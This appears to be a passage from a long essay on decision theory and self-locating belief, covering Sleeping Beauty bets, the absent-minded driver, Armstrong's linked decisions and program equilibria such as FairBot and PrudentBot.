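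Causal thirders can also face a sure loss. Briggs assumes that each bet pays the same amount whatever Beauty does at other wakings, which was not true of the unanimous vote. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty accepts an even bet that wins £3.50 on heads and loses £3.50 on tails. If she expects to vote yes when she wakes, and does, the vote costs £4 on heads and earns £3 on tails, so she loses 50p overall either way.

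Philosophers also disagree about whether a sure loss proves irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer who is open to a Dutch book need not be irrational. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the evidential thirder, who pays too much for the coupon. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will see that Briggs's two bets lose money together and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she will already have taken the first bet when she wakes up. Given her evidence, tails is now more likely than heads, and she has no reason to decide as if it were still Sunday.

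This is consistent, but a non-indexical Beauty's cause will be $5 poorer however the coin landed, and it is the same cause she had on Sunday.

The post also argues that beliefs about the coin should not vary with one's theory of choice or concern for other people, and this argument doesn't depend on excusing that loss. On Briggs's view, someone undecided between CDT and EDT would have no settled credence in heads, and someone who changed her mind about Newcomb's problem might have to revise her credence without having learned anything about the coin. The post holds that beliefs have a use apart from betting, because they also record what a person expects to see.

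The post also discusses an example of Paul Christiano's in which the double counting involves ordinary evidence. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true, and its user raises her probability for the statement from 1/2 to 99%. Suppose many copies of her are using such calculators and she cares about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99 in every 100 copies see the same report, but if it is false, only 1 in 100 does. Under EDT she counts all the copies who would make the same bet, so she multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by another 99 and will bet at up to 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks she should clearly bet with 99% confidence. If so, an evidential reasoner with enough copies has to avoid counting the calculator's report twice, just as Beauty has to avoid counting her awakenings twice.

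### The absent-minded driver

The coupon is an easy case for causal reasoning because the purchases don't affect each other's value. In the absent-minded driver, a problem Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997, the value of one choice depends on another. A motorway has two exits that look the same, and when the driver reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a bad area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

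Since he can't tell the exits apart, he can only choose one probability, p, of continuing at each. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has a probability of p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². The policy is therefore worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth nothing.

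Suppose his policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and he now finds himself at an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so SIA gives them probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2/3, or 3/5 and 2/5. Under CDT, he considers changing only what he does at this exit and assumes that he follows the policy at the other.

- If he exits, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. The expected value is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
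- If he continues at the first exit, he will go home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. The expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the policy, but also no positive reason to continue with a probability of exactly 2/3. CDT with SIA endorses the policy once he expects to follow it.

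We can run the same calculation for the other combinations. For CDT, we find the policy that the driver would have no reason to abandon, and for EDT, we find the policy with the highest expected value conditional on his following it.

| Combination | Probability of continuing | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | about 0.74 | about 1.32 |
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 2/3 | 4/3 |
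| EDT with SIA | about 0.53 | about 1.28 |

As with the coupon, the middle two combinations match the plan that was best in advance, and the other two depart from it in opposite directions.

### What the theorems guarantee

The driver succeeds because he prefers to continue exactly when a slightly higher probability of continuing would have made a better plan. If he expects to continue with probability p, the causal advantage of continuing over exiting at the present exit is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is also the slope of the plan's expected payoff, 4p − 3p².

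This holds more generally because, when an agent changes her policy very slightly, the total effect is the sum of the effects of the change at each decision point, plus a much smaller amount from changing several points at once. CDT ignores only this smaller amount. SIA weights the sum correctly because it weights each decision point by how often the agent can expect to reach it.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, when one forgetful agent or exact copies with the same goal make all the decisions, CDT with SIA endorses every policy that is best in advance. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later showed that CDT with SIA endorses a policy exactly when the value in advance has a zero or negative slope as probability starts to shift from that policy towards any act. Jessica Taylor's forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a similar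 result for agents who can observe something about their situation but remember nothing. A comment on the post extends it to EDT with a version of SSA.

The converse is false, because CDT with SIA can endorse a policy that is not the best. Taylor compares this to a game in which all the players want the same thing but can still be in a bad Nash equilibrium. No player can improve the outcome alone, although they could together.

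The theorem also requires that the agent can randomise. If the driver had to choose between always continuing and always exiting, he should always continue, which is worth 1. But if he expected to do that, he would assign probability 1/2 to being at each exit, and exiting would have an expected value of 2, so he would want to exit. If he expected always to exit, he would be certain that he was at the first exit and would want to continue. Under CDT with SIA, he would therefore want to depart from whichever policy he expected to follow.

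Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy without copying it exactly. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora wakes twice with no memory in between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

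Dorothea can reproduce this formula by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under SIA she assigns probability 1/7 to being real. All seven want the best for the real Dorothea, so they share a goal even though the twins don't.

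CDT then endorses three policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best policy available and is worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is the worst policy of all, worth only about 1.68. CDT with SIA endorses this policy because it checks only the slope of expected value, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

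An exact model with a fixed number of simulations exists only if the dependence is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues also describe a more general way of assigning beliefs that needs no simulations and works whenever the dependence is differentiable. Under it, CDT again endorses every policy that is best in advance. If the dependence has sudden jumps, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make CDT endorse the best policy every time.

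### Two buttons

The theorems leave a gap that a linking can fill. A simple game, not taken from any of the works discussed here, illustrates this. Two non-indexical copies sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Each press takes 1 unit of value from their shared cause, and the cause gains 10 units only if both copies press, for a net gain of 8. There are two copies whatever happens, so SSA and SIA give the same probabilities.

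If a causal copy thinks the other will press with probability q, she values pressing at 10q − 1, so she presses if q is above 1/10. If she expects the other to press, she presses too, and they reach the best outcome. If she expects the other not to, pressing would only waste 1, so she doesn't press. Her copy reasons the same way, and the cause gets nothing. Both policies are stable, and CDT doesn't determine which one to expect.

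A third stable policy is for each copy to press with probability 1/10. If each copy presses with probability p, the expected gain for the cause is 10p² − 2p. At p = 1/10, each copy is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so CDT endorses the policy, but the cause has an expected loss of 0.1, the largest for any value of p.

Copies who believe "we will both press or neither of us will" compare 8 for both pressing with 0 for neither pressing, so both press. The belief is self-confirming, and it leads them to the best outcome regardless of what they would otherwise have expected of each other.

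A causal theorist can accept most of this. Once each copy expects the other to press, pressing is the best act by causal standards, which was not true of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma between selfish copies. Each copy needs a reason to expect the other to press, but she doesn't have to believe that her own choice settles the other's. If the copies had a common past, as Beauty's awakenings have Sunday, their earlier self could decide that both would press, and neither would later have a reason to change the plan. In the incubator there is no earlier self to make the plan, so the copies need some other reason to expect each other to press.

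## Linkings between agents that are similar but not identical

The two copies in the button game had the same goal and reasoned in the same way. Most agents who might hope to decide alike have less in common, but the self-confirmation test still applies to them. Armstrong tries it on pairs of agents who serve the same cause but differ by five pence.

### A five-pence cost

Two agents, Nora and Rita, are devoted to the same cause. Nora doesn't mind trading, but Rita dislikes it and suffers a personal loss worth 5p if she buys the coupon. Nora doesn't care about Rita's loss. If the coin lands tails, both exist. If it lands heads, only one exists, and she is equally likely to be Nora or Rita. As before, the coupon costs £x and pays £1 on tails.

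In the 2011 paper that introduced this example, if the agents treat their decisions as unconnected, each counts only her own purchase, so Nora values buying at ½ − x and Rita values it at 0.45 − x. If they both believe "we will decide the same", each also counts the other's purchase on tails, so Nora's value becomes 1 − (3/2)x and Rita's becomes 0.95 − (3/2)x.

| Price | Nora, unlinked | Rita, unlinked | Nora, linked | Rita, linked |
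|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | −10p | −15p | +10p | +5p |
| 66p | −16p | −21p | +1p | −4p |

At 60p, Nora and Rita both buy if they believe the linking and both refuse if they don't, so the belief comes true. At 66p, Nora would buy and Rita would refuse if they believed it, so the belief would be false. Module N, the line of code that accepts a linking only after checking what both agents would do, therefore rejects it at this price. Both agents then refuse, so their decisions still match, but only because neither relies on the linking.

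By these formulas, Nora buys at any price below £2/3, or about 66.7p, and Rita buys at any price below £0.95 ÷ 1.5, or about 63.3p. The linking is therefore self-confirming below 63.3p, where both buy, and above 66.7p, where both refuse. It fails between those prices, where only Nora buys. It makes no difference below 45p, because both agents would buy without it.

Armstrong's principles for identical agents don't cover Nora and Rita, because they value a joint purchase differently. The 2011 paper therefore proposes a weaker condition, that all the agents agree on which linked decision is best. At 60p they agree, although buying is worth 10p to Nora and only 5p to Rita. We could replace Rita with a second Nora without changing the best decision, and the argument for identical agents would then apply. The causal theorist's earlier objection applies here too.

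### A dispute about the figures

When Armstrong posted the example on a forum, a reader objected that the agents don't need a linking to buy at 60p. Nora is certain to exist on tails but has only an even chance of existing on heads. If she updates on her existence, her probability for heads falls to ⅓. Her expected gain from buying is then about 6.7p (⅔ × 40p − ⅓ × 60p), even if she counts only her own purchase. Rita's is about 1.7p after subtracting her 5p, so she buys too.

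Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid updating on "I exist" because people don't agree on anthropic probabilities. He showed that the answer easily changes if we instead ask whether Nora exists and whether you are Nora. On tails, Nora certainly exists, but you could be either agent, so the chance that the coin lands tails and you are Nora is 1/4. The chance that it lands heads and you are Nora is also 1/4, so if you are Nora, heads and tails are equally likely. He thought questions like this were confused enough to be worth avoiding, and he didn't claim that this was the right way to reason about them. The reader accepted the calculation once it was clear what each agent valued.

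The objection does show that the unlinked figures depend on a disputed assumption. They combine causal reasoning with SSA, the combination that also undervalued the coupon for identical copies. With SIA, the agents buy at 60p without a linking, as the reader said. But the linking still matters at 62p, where Rita's unlinked value under SIA is −0.3p and her linked value is +2p. Nora would buy at that price in any case, but Rita buys only because she believes that if she refused, Nora would too.

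### A five-pence bonus

In the 2017 revision, each agent has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. Armstrong says that "we will decide the same" is self-confirming below £2/3 and above £2/3 + 5p (about 71.7p). Both agents buy below the first price and refuse above the second, whether or not they have the 5p bonus. At some prices in between, only an agent with the bonus buys. On tails, the two agents have different valuations half the time, so at those prices the belief is false half the time.

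The upper limit is safe, but it may be higher than it needs to be. If an agent counts only her own 5p, a linked purchase is worth 1 − (3/2)x + 0.05 to her, and she stops buying at 70p. Both agents would then refuse at prices between 70p and 71.7p, and the linking would pass there too. The stated limit is exact if she adds 5p for every coupon either agent buys. She expects one and a half purchases, which adds 7.5p and raises her limit to 71.7p.

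Armstrong would like a result for the prices where the linking fails, but he only indicates the difficulties in a footnote. At those prices the linking is self-confirming only with a certain probability, and agents with and without the bonus will prefer different linkings. He also asks whether the agents should decide before or after they learn their own valuations, but doesn't answer.

The timing can change the decision, for example at a price of 68p. Suppose each agent chooses a plan before she knows her valuation, expects the other to choose the same plan, and counts only her own bonus.

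- If both always buy, the cause loses an expected 2p, and her own expected bonus is 2.5p. The plan is worth 0.5p to her.
- If each buys only when she has the bonus, the expected loss to the cause falls to 1p. Her expected bonus is still 2.5p, so the plan is worth 1.5p.

She therefore prefers to buy only if she turns out to have the bonus. Suppose instead that she learns she has it before she works out the value of buying. She gives heads and tails equal weight, and expects the other agent, if there is one, to buy half the time. Buying is then worth ½ × (−68p) + ½ × (32p + 16p) + 5p = −5p, so she refuses. The agents are identical until they learn their valuations, so they could accept the linking "we will follow the same plan" even when "we will decide the same" would fail. They would then have to keep to the plan after learning their valuations.

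### The presumptuous philosopher

A difference of five pence affects the linking only over a narrow range of prices. In the presumptuous philosopher case, the agents' goals differ so much that the linking fails at almost any stakes.

The philosopher, who relies on SIA, will keep betting on the larger universe despite strong experimental evidence against it. If that universe has 10²⁴ times as many observers as the smaller one, as in Armstrong's 2017 version, he bets at odds of 10²⁴ to one.

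The argument works only if the larger universe contains more presumptuous philosophers, as well as more observers. If each universe had exactly one such philosopher, SIA would favour neither universe, because an observer would be 10²⁴ times more likely to exist in the larger universe than in the smaller one, but 10²⁴ times less likely to be the presumptuous philosopher there. Armstrong therefore assumes one such philosopher in the smaller universe and 10²⁴ in the larger.

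Suppose each philosopher can take a bet that wins £1 if the universe is the larger one and loses £L if it is the smaller one. If the philosophers are psychologically selfish, they accept when L is less than 1. If they are altruistic total utilitarians, they accept when L is less than 10²⁴, which Armstrong considers no stranger than maximising expected utility in any other case with very large stakes. He also suggests that people tend to imagine the philosopher as selfish and Sleeping Beauty as serving a single cause, which may be why SIA seems absurd in the philosopher's case and reasonable in Sleeping Beauty's.

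In a mixed group, the linking "we will all decide the same" therefore fails whenever L is between 1 and 10²⁴. With Nora and Rita, it failed over a range of about 3p.

An altruist could also lose by believing in the linking in that range. Suppose the single philosopher in the smaller universe is an altruist, and so are half of those in the larger universe. Only the altruists' decisions are linked at these stakes, so if they all bet, there are 5 × 10²³ winners. The altruist also cares about the selfish philosophers' winnings, but his decision to bet isn't linked to theirs. He should therefore refuse if L is above 5 × 10²³. If he believed the selfish philosophers would follow him, he would count twice as many winners and accept some bets with a negative expected value.

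### How sure an agent has to be

An agent can check the source code of a program, but she usually has to guess how similar another person is to her. Armstrong acknowledged in 2011 that the probability of a link would be more useful in practice than a proof of one, and that one might reasonably cooperate with broadly similar people in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks his theory could treat this uncertainty like any other, but he leaves the details out of the paper as beyond its scope.

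His one illustration models a selfish Beauty as an even mixture of a non-indexical Beauty and Sleeping Anti-Beauty, who hates her copy. These two differ in how they value the copy's gains, but both are certain that the copy will decide as they do. The illustration therefore doesn't show how an agent should act when she is unsure whether the other agent will decide as she does.

We can work that out for the standard prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that it is the same whichever choice the first player makes. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability p and otherwise 0. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability p and otherwise 3. Cooperating is better if

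2p > p + 3(1 − p),

which means that p is greater than 3/4. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid 2.5 instead of 2, it would be 2/3.

A causal theorist will still defect, whatever p is. Even for someone who accepts the calculation, a high rate of agreement isn't enough to justify cooperating. Two strangers who each independently defect 95% of the time will make the same choice about 90% of the time, but if one cooperates, the other has only a 5% chance of doing the same. The relevant probability is the chance of a match given each act, which for copies is high whether they cooperate or defect.

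The chance that two players decide alike is also different from the chance that they are linked, since players who aren't linked may still match by luck. Suppose that a fraction q of the people an agent might meet are copies of her, and the rest always defect. She expects 2q if she cooperates and gets 1 if she defects, so she should cooperate if more than half of them are copies. The threshold would still be 1/2 if the rest sometimes cooperated, independently of her, because she gains one unit by defecting against each of them and one unit by cooperating with each copy.

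At 60p, the unlinked figures imply that if Nora and Rita both exist, each does best when she refuses and the other buys. For Nora, refusing alone is worth 20p, buying together 10p, refusing together nothing, and buying alone −10p. These are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs on a different scale, so she buys only if she thinks the probability that Rita will match her is above 3/4. Rita also pays 5p whenever she herself buys, which raises her threshold to 7/8. If each thinks there is an 80% chance that they will decide alike, Nora buys and Rita refuses. If both were certain that they would decide alike, both would buy, and their belief would be correct.

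*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* reports experiments on how people respond to thresholds of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of choices were cooperative when the threshold was 0.61, and 43.5% were when it was 0.83. In the game of chicken, which has the same structure as hawk and dove, the figure fell from 95.2% at a threshold of 0.35 to 54.7% at 0.82. This is what we would expect if people cooperate when they think the other player is similar enough. But changing the threshold means changing the payoffs, and a game with a lower threshold offers more for cooperating or less for defecting, which could lead people to cooperate even if they never think about similarity.

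### Players who face different choices

Nora and Rita receive the same offer, so it is clear what it would mean for them to make the same decision. In many games, the players' acts don't correspond in this way. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an example in which each of two players chooses *a* or *b*. They get 2 each if the first chooses *b* and the second chooses *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Players who consider only matching acts will both choose *b* and get 1 each. If we swapped the names of the second player's acts, the same players would get 2 each, although nothing else about the game would have changed.

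Even when the acts correspond, the players may rank the matching outcomes differently. Suppose Ann prefers Bach, Bob prefers Stravinsky, and both believe that they will choose the same concert. Ann then chooses Bach and Bob chooses Stravinsky, so the belief is false and they get nothing. Randomising doesn't help. Tohmé and Viglizzo consider having both players choose Bach with the same probability, and find that no single probability is best for both, because Ann would want both of them to choose Bach for certain and Bob would want both to choose Stravinsky.

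In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games. His players assume that each of them predicts the outcome correctly and acts rationally, and that this would still have been true if any of them had chosen differently. They don't assume that they will choose the same act. The method covers games in which players choose definite acts and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

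To find the solution, we first work out the most each player can guarantee herself and eliminate every outcome that gives some player less, since she would not knowingly have taken part in it. We then recalculate the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes, and repeat. If one outcome is left at the end, Fourny calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which eliminates the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. This leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With only these two outcomes left, cooperating guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection. The players end up comparing the same two outcomes as copies who believe "we will decide the same", without assuming that their choices would match.

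The next game is one of Fourny's, with the acts renamed. The first player chooses a row and the second a column, and the first player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The first player gets at least 5 if he chooses Bottom, and the second gets at least 3 if she chooses Right. Only three outcomes give both players that much: Top and Left (6, 8), Bottom and Centre (8, 5), and Bottom and Right (5, 6).

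In the next round, the first player can count on 6 from Top, because the only remaining outcome in that row is (6, 8). Similarly, the second player can count on 8 from Left. Top and Left is the only outcome that gives the first player at least 6 and the second at least 8, so it is the solution. The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which is worse for both.

A causal theorist will point out that the first player could get 7 instead of 6 by switching to Bottom while the second player stays with Left. Fourny replies that if the first player had chosen Bottom, the second would have predicted it and would not have chosen Left, because Left would then have given her 0. Fourny adds that this claim about what would have happened doesn't imply that one player's choice causes the other's.

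The second round is harder to accept. The second player counts Left as safe because the outcome in which it gives her 0 has been eliminated, and it was eliminated because she wouldn't choose Left if she expected that outcome. But if her prediction could be wrong, Left could still give her 0. Fourny allows that the players need only believe that they predict each other correctly, and if both believe it, they do reach (6, 8). If only the second player believes it, she chooses Left and gets 0, because an ordinary opponent chooses Bottom, which is better for him against every column.

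Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But it isn't always better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium, and some games have no such equilibrium. Of 12 million games with three acts for each player, about 9 million had one.

Hawk and dove is one of the games without a solution, although linked copies would both play dove. Playing dove guarantees at least 2, which eliminates the outcome where both play hawk and get nothing. Playing hawk then guarantees 7, since in every remaining outcome where one player plays hawk, the other plays dove. No outcome gives 7 to both players, so the second round eliminates all the remaining outcomes.

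By excluding ties, Fourny also avoids a problem that superrational players can face in a symmetric game. Tohmé and Viglizzo describe a game with three acts, in which two players get 3 each if both choose *a* or both choose *b*, 2 each if both choose *c*, and nothing if they choose differently. Acts *a* and *b* are equally good, so the players can't use superrational reasoning to choose between them. Even if they are certain that they share every relevant belief, they can choose different acts and get nothing. If each picked *a* or *b* by tossing a coin, they would average 1.5 each, less than they would get from *c*. Exact deterministic copies would get 3 each, because whatever led one to choose *a* would lead the other to choose it too. Players who are merely similar need some other way to settle on the same act.

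## How agents could come to accept the same linking

A self-confirming linking comes true only if all the agents believe it, so an agent who accepts one needs some reason to think the others will too. Armstrong explores this with an imaginary brand, a mark that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate. Suppose a machine is about to make two copies of a woman, and the copies will then play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. She doesn't favour either copy, so she wants both to take the brand, which will give them a payoff of 2 each instead of 1.

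If the copies already exist when someone offers them the brand, a causal reasoner will turn it down, because taking it doesn't cause the other copy to take it and commits her to an act that earns her one unit less whatever the other copy does. Both copies therefore refuse the brand and then defect. Their common ancestor didn't have this problem, because her one decision could cause what both copies did.

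The refusal depends on what the brand does when only one copy bears it. So far we have assumed that a bearer must cooperate with everybody. A visible brand could instead make her cooperate with other bearers but leave her free to defect against anyone else. A copy who takes this brand gets 2 if the other copy takes it and 1 otherwise, while a copy who refuses gets 1 either way. Even a causal reasoner could accept it, since it might help her and can't hurt her.

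Nobody has such a brand, so Armstrong substitutes an open promise, or precommitment. In 2011 he treated precommitment as an extension of diachronic consistency, because an agent who has decided what to do binds her later selves to do it, and nobody can profit from a predictable change of mind. A promise can replace the brand only if it binds the agent and the others can tell she has made it. Agents who want different outcomes may also race to promise first. Copies who can't communicate would have to make their promises before they separated, or each work out what the other would have promised.

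### Module N

Armstrong's module N, the line of code that would let Nora and Rita both buy the coupon at 60p, lets a program work out for itself whether to accept a linking. With it, program A accepts the hypothesis H that its decision is linked with program B's if B also has module N and the two would make the same decision after both accepting H.

Programs A and B would each be right to accept H only if the other accepts it. If A tries to predict B, it has to work out what B predicts about A, which depends on what A predicts about B, and so on without end. Checking for consistency doesn't settle the answer either, because both programs would be right if they both accepted H and also if they both rejected it.

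Module N avoids the regress by working out what would happen if both programs accepted H, without first finding out whether they will. But A still has to recognise module N in another program. If A looks for an identical line of code, it will reject a program that does the same job with different code. If A tries to predict whether B would accept H, the regress returns. Armstrong says that the module triggers only if the agents can prove that accepting H will make H true, but he doesn't construct programs that find such proofs about each other. Game theorists and logicians have constructed such programs for the prisoner's dilemma.

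### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the players receive the usual payoffs. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised the idea in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the concept to Howard, whose MIRROR program cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

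Two MIRROR programs are in equilibrium. A player who submits a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other player's MIRROR also defects. A causal theorist can accept this reasoning, because the code a player submits affects what the other program does. Submitting MIRROR is like taking the visible brand.

Tennenholtz also proved that cooperation is only one of many equilibria. According to the summary in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008), even programs without loops can sustain any mixed-strategy outcome that is individually rational, meaning it gives each player at least what she could guarantee for herself. Mutual defection also meets this condition, so readable code makes many joint decisions possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

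MIRROR is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two versions will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, although comments don't affect what a program does. The same happens if one player writes in Python and the other in C++. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to choose them in advance. Players who rely on matching code must already have settled on the same text, which is much the same problem as settling on the same linking.

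A more flexible program might run its opponent's code and copy what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with FairBot, a program that looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

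Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem likely to defect because each needs proof that the other will cooperate and neither will make the first move. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either answered at first that the bots would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also explained why a program might take 5 when it could have had 10. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic can prove P". The theorem states that

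if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

To prove this, we use the diagonal lemma, which gives us a sentence, S, that is provably equivalent to □S → P. In words, S means "if this sentence is provable, then P". We can then carry out the following argument in Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then □S → P is also provable, because it is equivalent to S.
2. If S is provable, the statement that S is provable is itself provable. Together with □S → P, this gives a proof of P.
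3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
4. This conclusion is exactly what S states, so we have now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives us P.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first cooperates" and B the statement "the second cooperates". From the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A. If Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each statement separately, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the programs' code, so it proves

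□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The programs don't need identical code. Barasz and colleagues note that the argument also works if the players use different programming languages, and even different formal systems if these have enough in common.

"We will both cooperate" is true here for much the same reason as a self-confirming linking, since a proof of it leads both programs to cooperate, which makes it true. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection would have seemed just as consistent. The programs cooperate because FairBot is written to do so when it finds a proof of cooperation.

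Suppose we reverse FairBot's rule, so that a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs will both defect, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though the rule looks more trusting than FairBot's. So Löb's theorem can bring programs to a shared conclusion, but which conclusion they reach depends on the rule their designers gave them.

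No computer could run FairBot exactly as described, because no algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If k is large enough, two of these limited FairBots cooperate. Many pairs of different programs also cooperate, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The searches might still take too long to be practical.

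Critch also uses FairBot to criticise causal decision theory. Two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal theorist may think the second program should print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2. Critch answers that this outcome is logically impossible, because the first FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that the second will cooperate.

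A causal theorist can still be consistent. Before the game, she would submit FairBot, because her code affects what the other program can prove. If she were deciding for herself in one of the rooms, she would defect, for the same reason she refused the original brand.

### Proving a link

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program closer to module N that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed in 2022. FairBot needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas CIMCIC needs only a proof that its opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. This conditional is a linking in the sense used here, and it excludes the outcome where CIMCIC cooperates and its opponent defects. When two CIMCICs play each other, both cooperate.

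Conditional statements like this one led to the spurious counterfactuals, but CIMCIC's rule protects it from them in the same way as playing chicken with the universe. If CIMCIC could prove that it won't cooperate, it would also have a proof of the conditional, so it would cooperate.

FairBot has another weakness: it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. The opponent's act doesn't depend on FairBot's, so an agent following anthropic decision theory (ADT) would have no linking to act on. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a man who has a cold and infects his friends to repay the virus for not mutating and making him much sicker.

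Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. To prove that FairBot ever defects, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would find a proof that even a program that always defects will cooperate.

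### Making the first move

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) resolves the circularity with a much simpler program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which doesn't need to prove anything. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against the ε-grounded Fair Bot and copies the opponent's action.

When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other, but every run has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 20 runs if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

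The program cooperates with a constant defector only with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, the defector expects

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

while a program that cooperates gets 2. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, a simulated game replaces the previous round.

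Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this approach is more practical than searching for proofs. It also treats two opponents alike if they always act alike, even if their code differs. But the original method doesn't generally work with three or more players. Each program might then have to run two others, each of which might run two more, and if ε is small the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues also study programs that make correlated random choices, and these programs do work in larger games.

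### What the agents need to know

Players who use these methods don't have to choose the same one. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded Fair Bot all cooperate with one another, although none of them cooperates with MIRROR. For example, when the ε-grounded program plays FairBot, it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make that program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

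The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, so PrudentBot needs a small change. It has to accept a proof that its opponent would probably defect against a constant defector, instead of requiring a proof that the opponent certainly would.

| Program | When it cooperates | What it needs to know about the other |
|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | The other program has identical code | The exact text of its code |
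| FairBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate | Enough about its code to prove what it will do |
| CIMCIC | It can prove that the other will cooperate if it does | Enough about its code to prove this conditional |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate with it but would defect against a constant defector | Enough about its code to prove how it treats both opponents |
| ε-grounded Fair Bot | At random with probability ε, and otherwise if the other cooperates when run | Code that it can run, even if it can't analyse it |

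All five need access to the other player's actual code. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and say that people's ability to read one another resembles it only very slightly.

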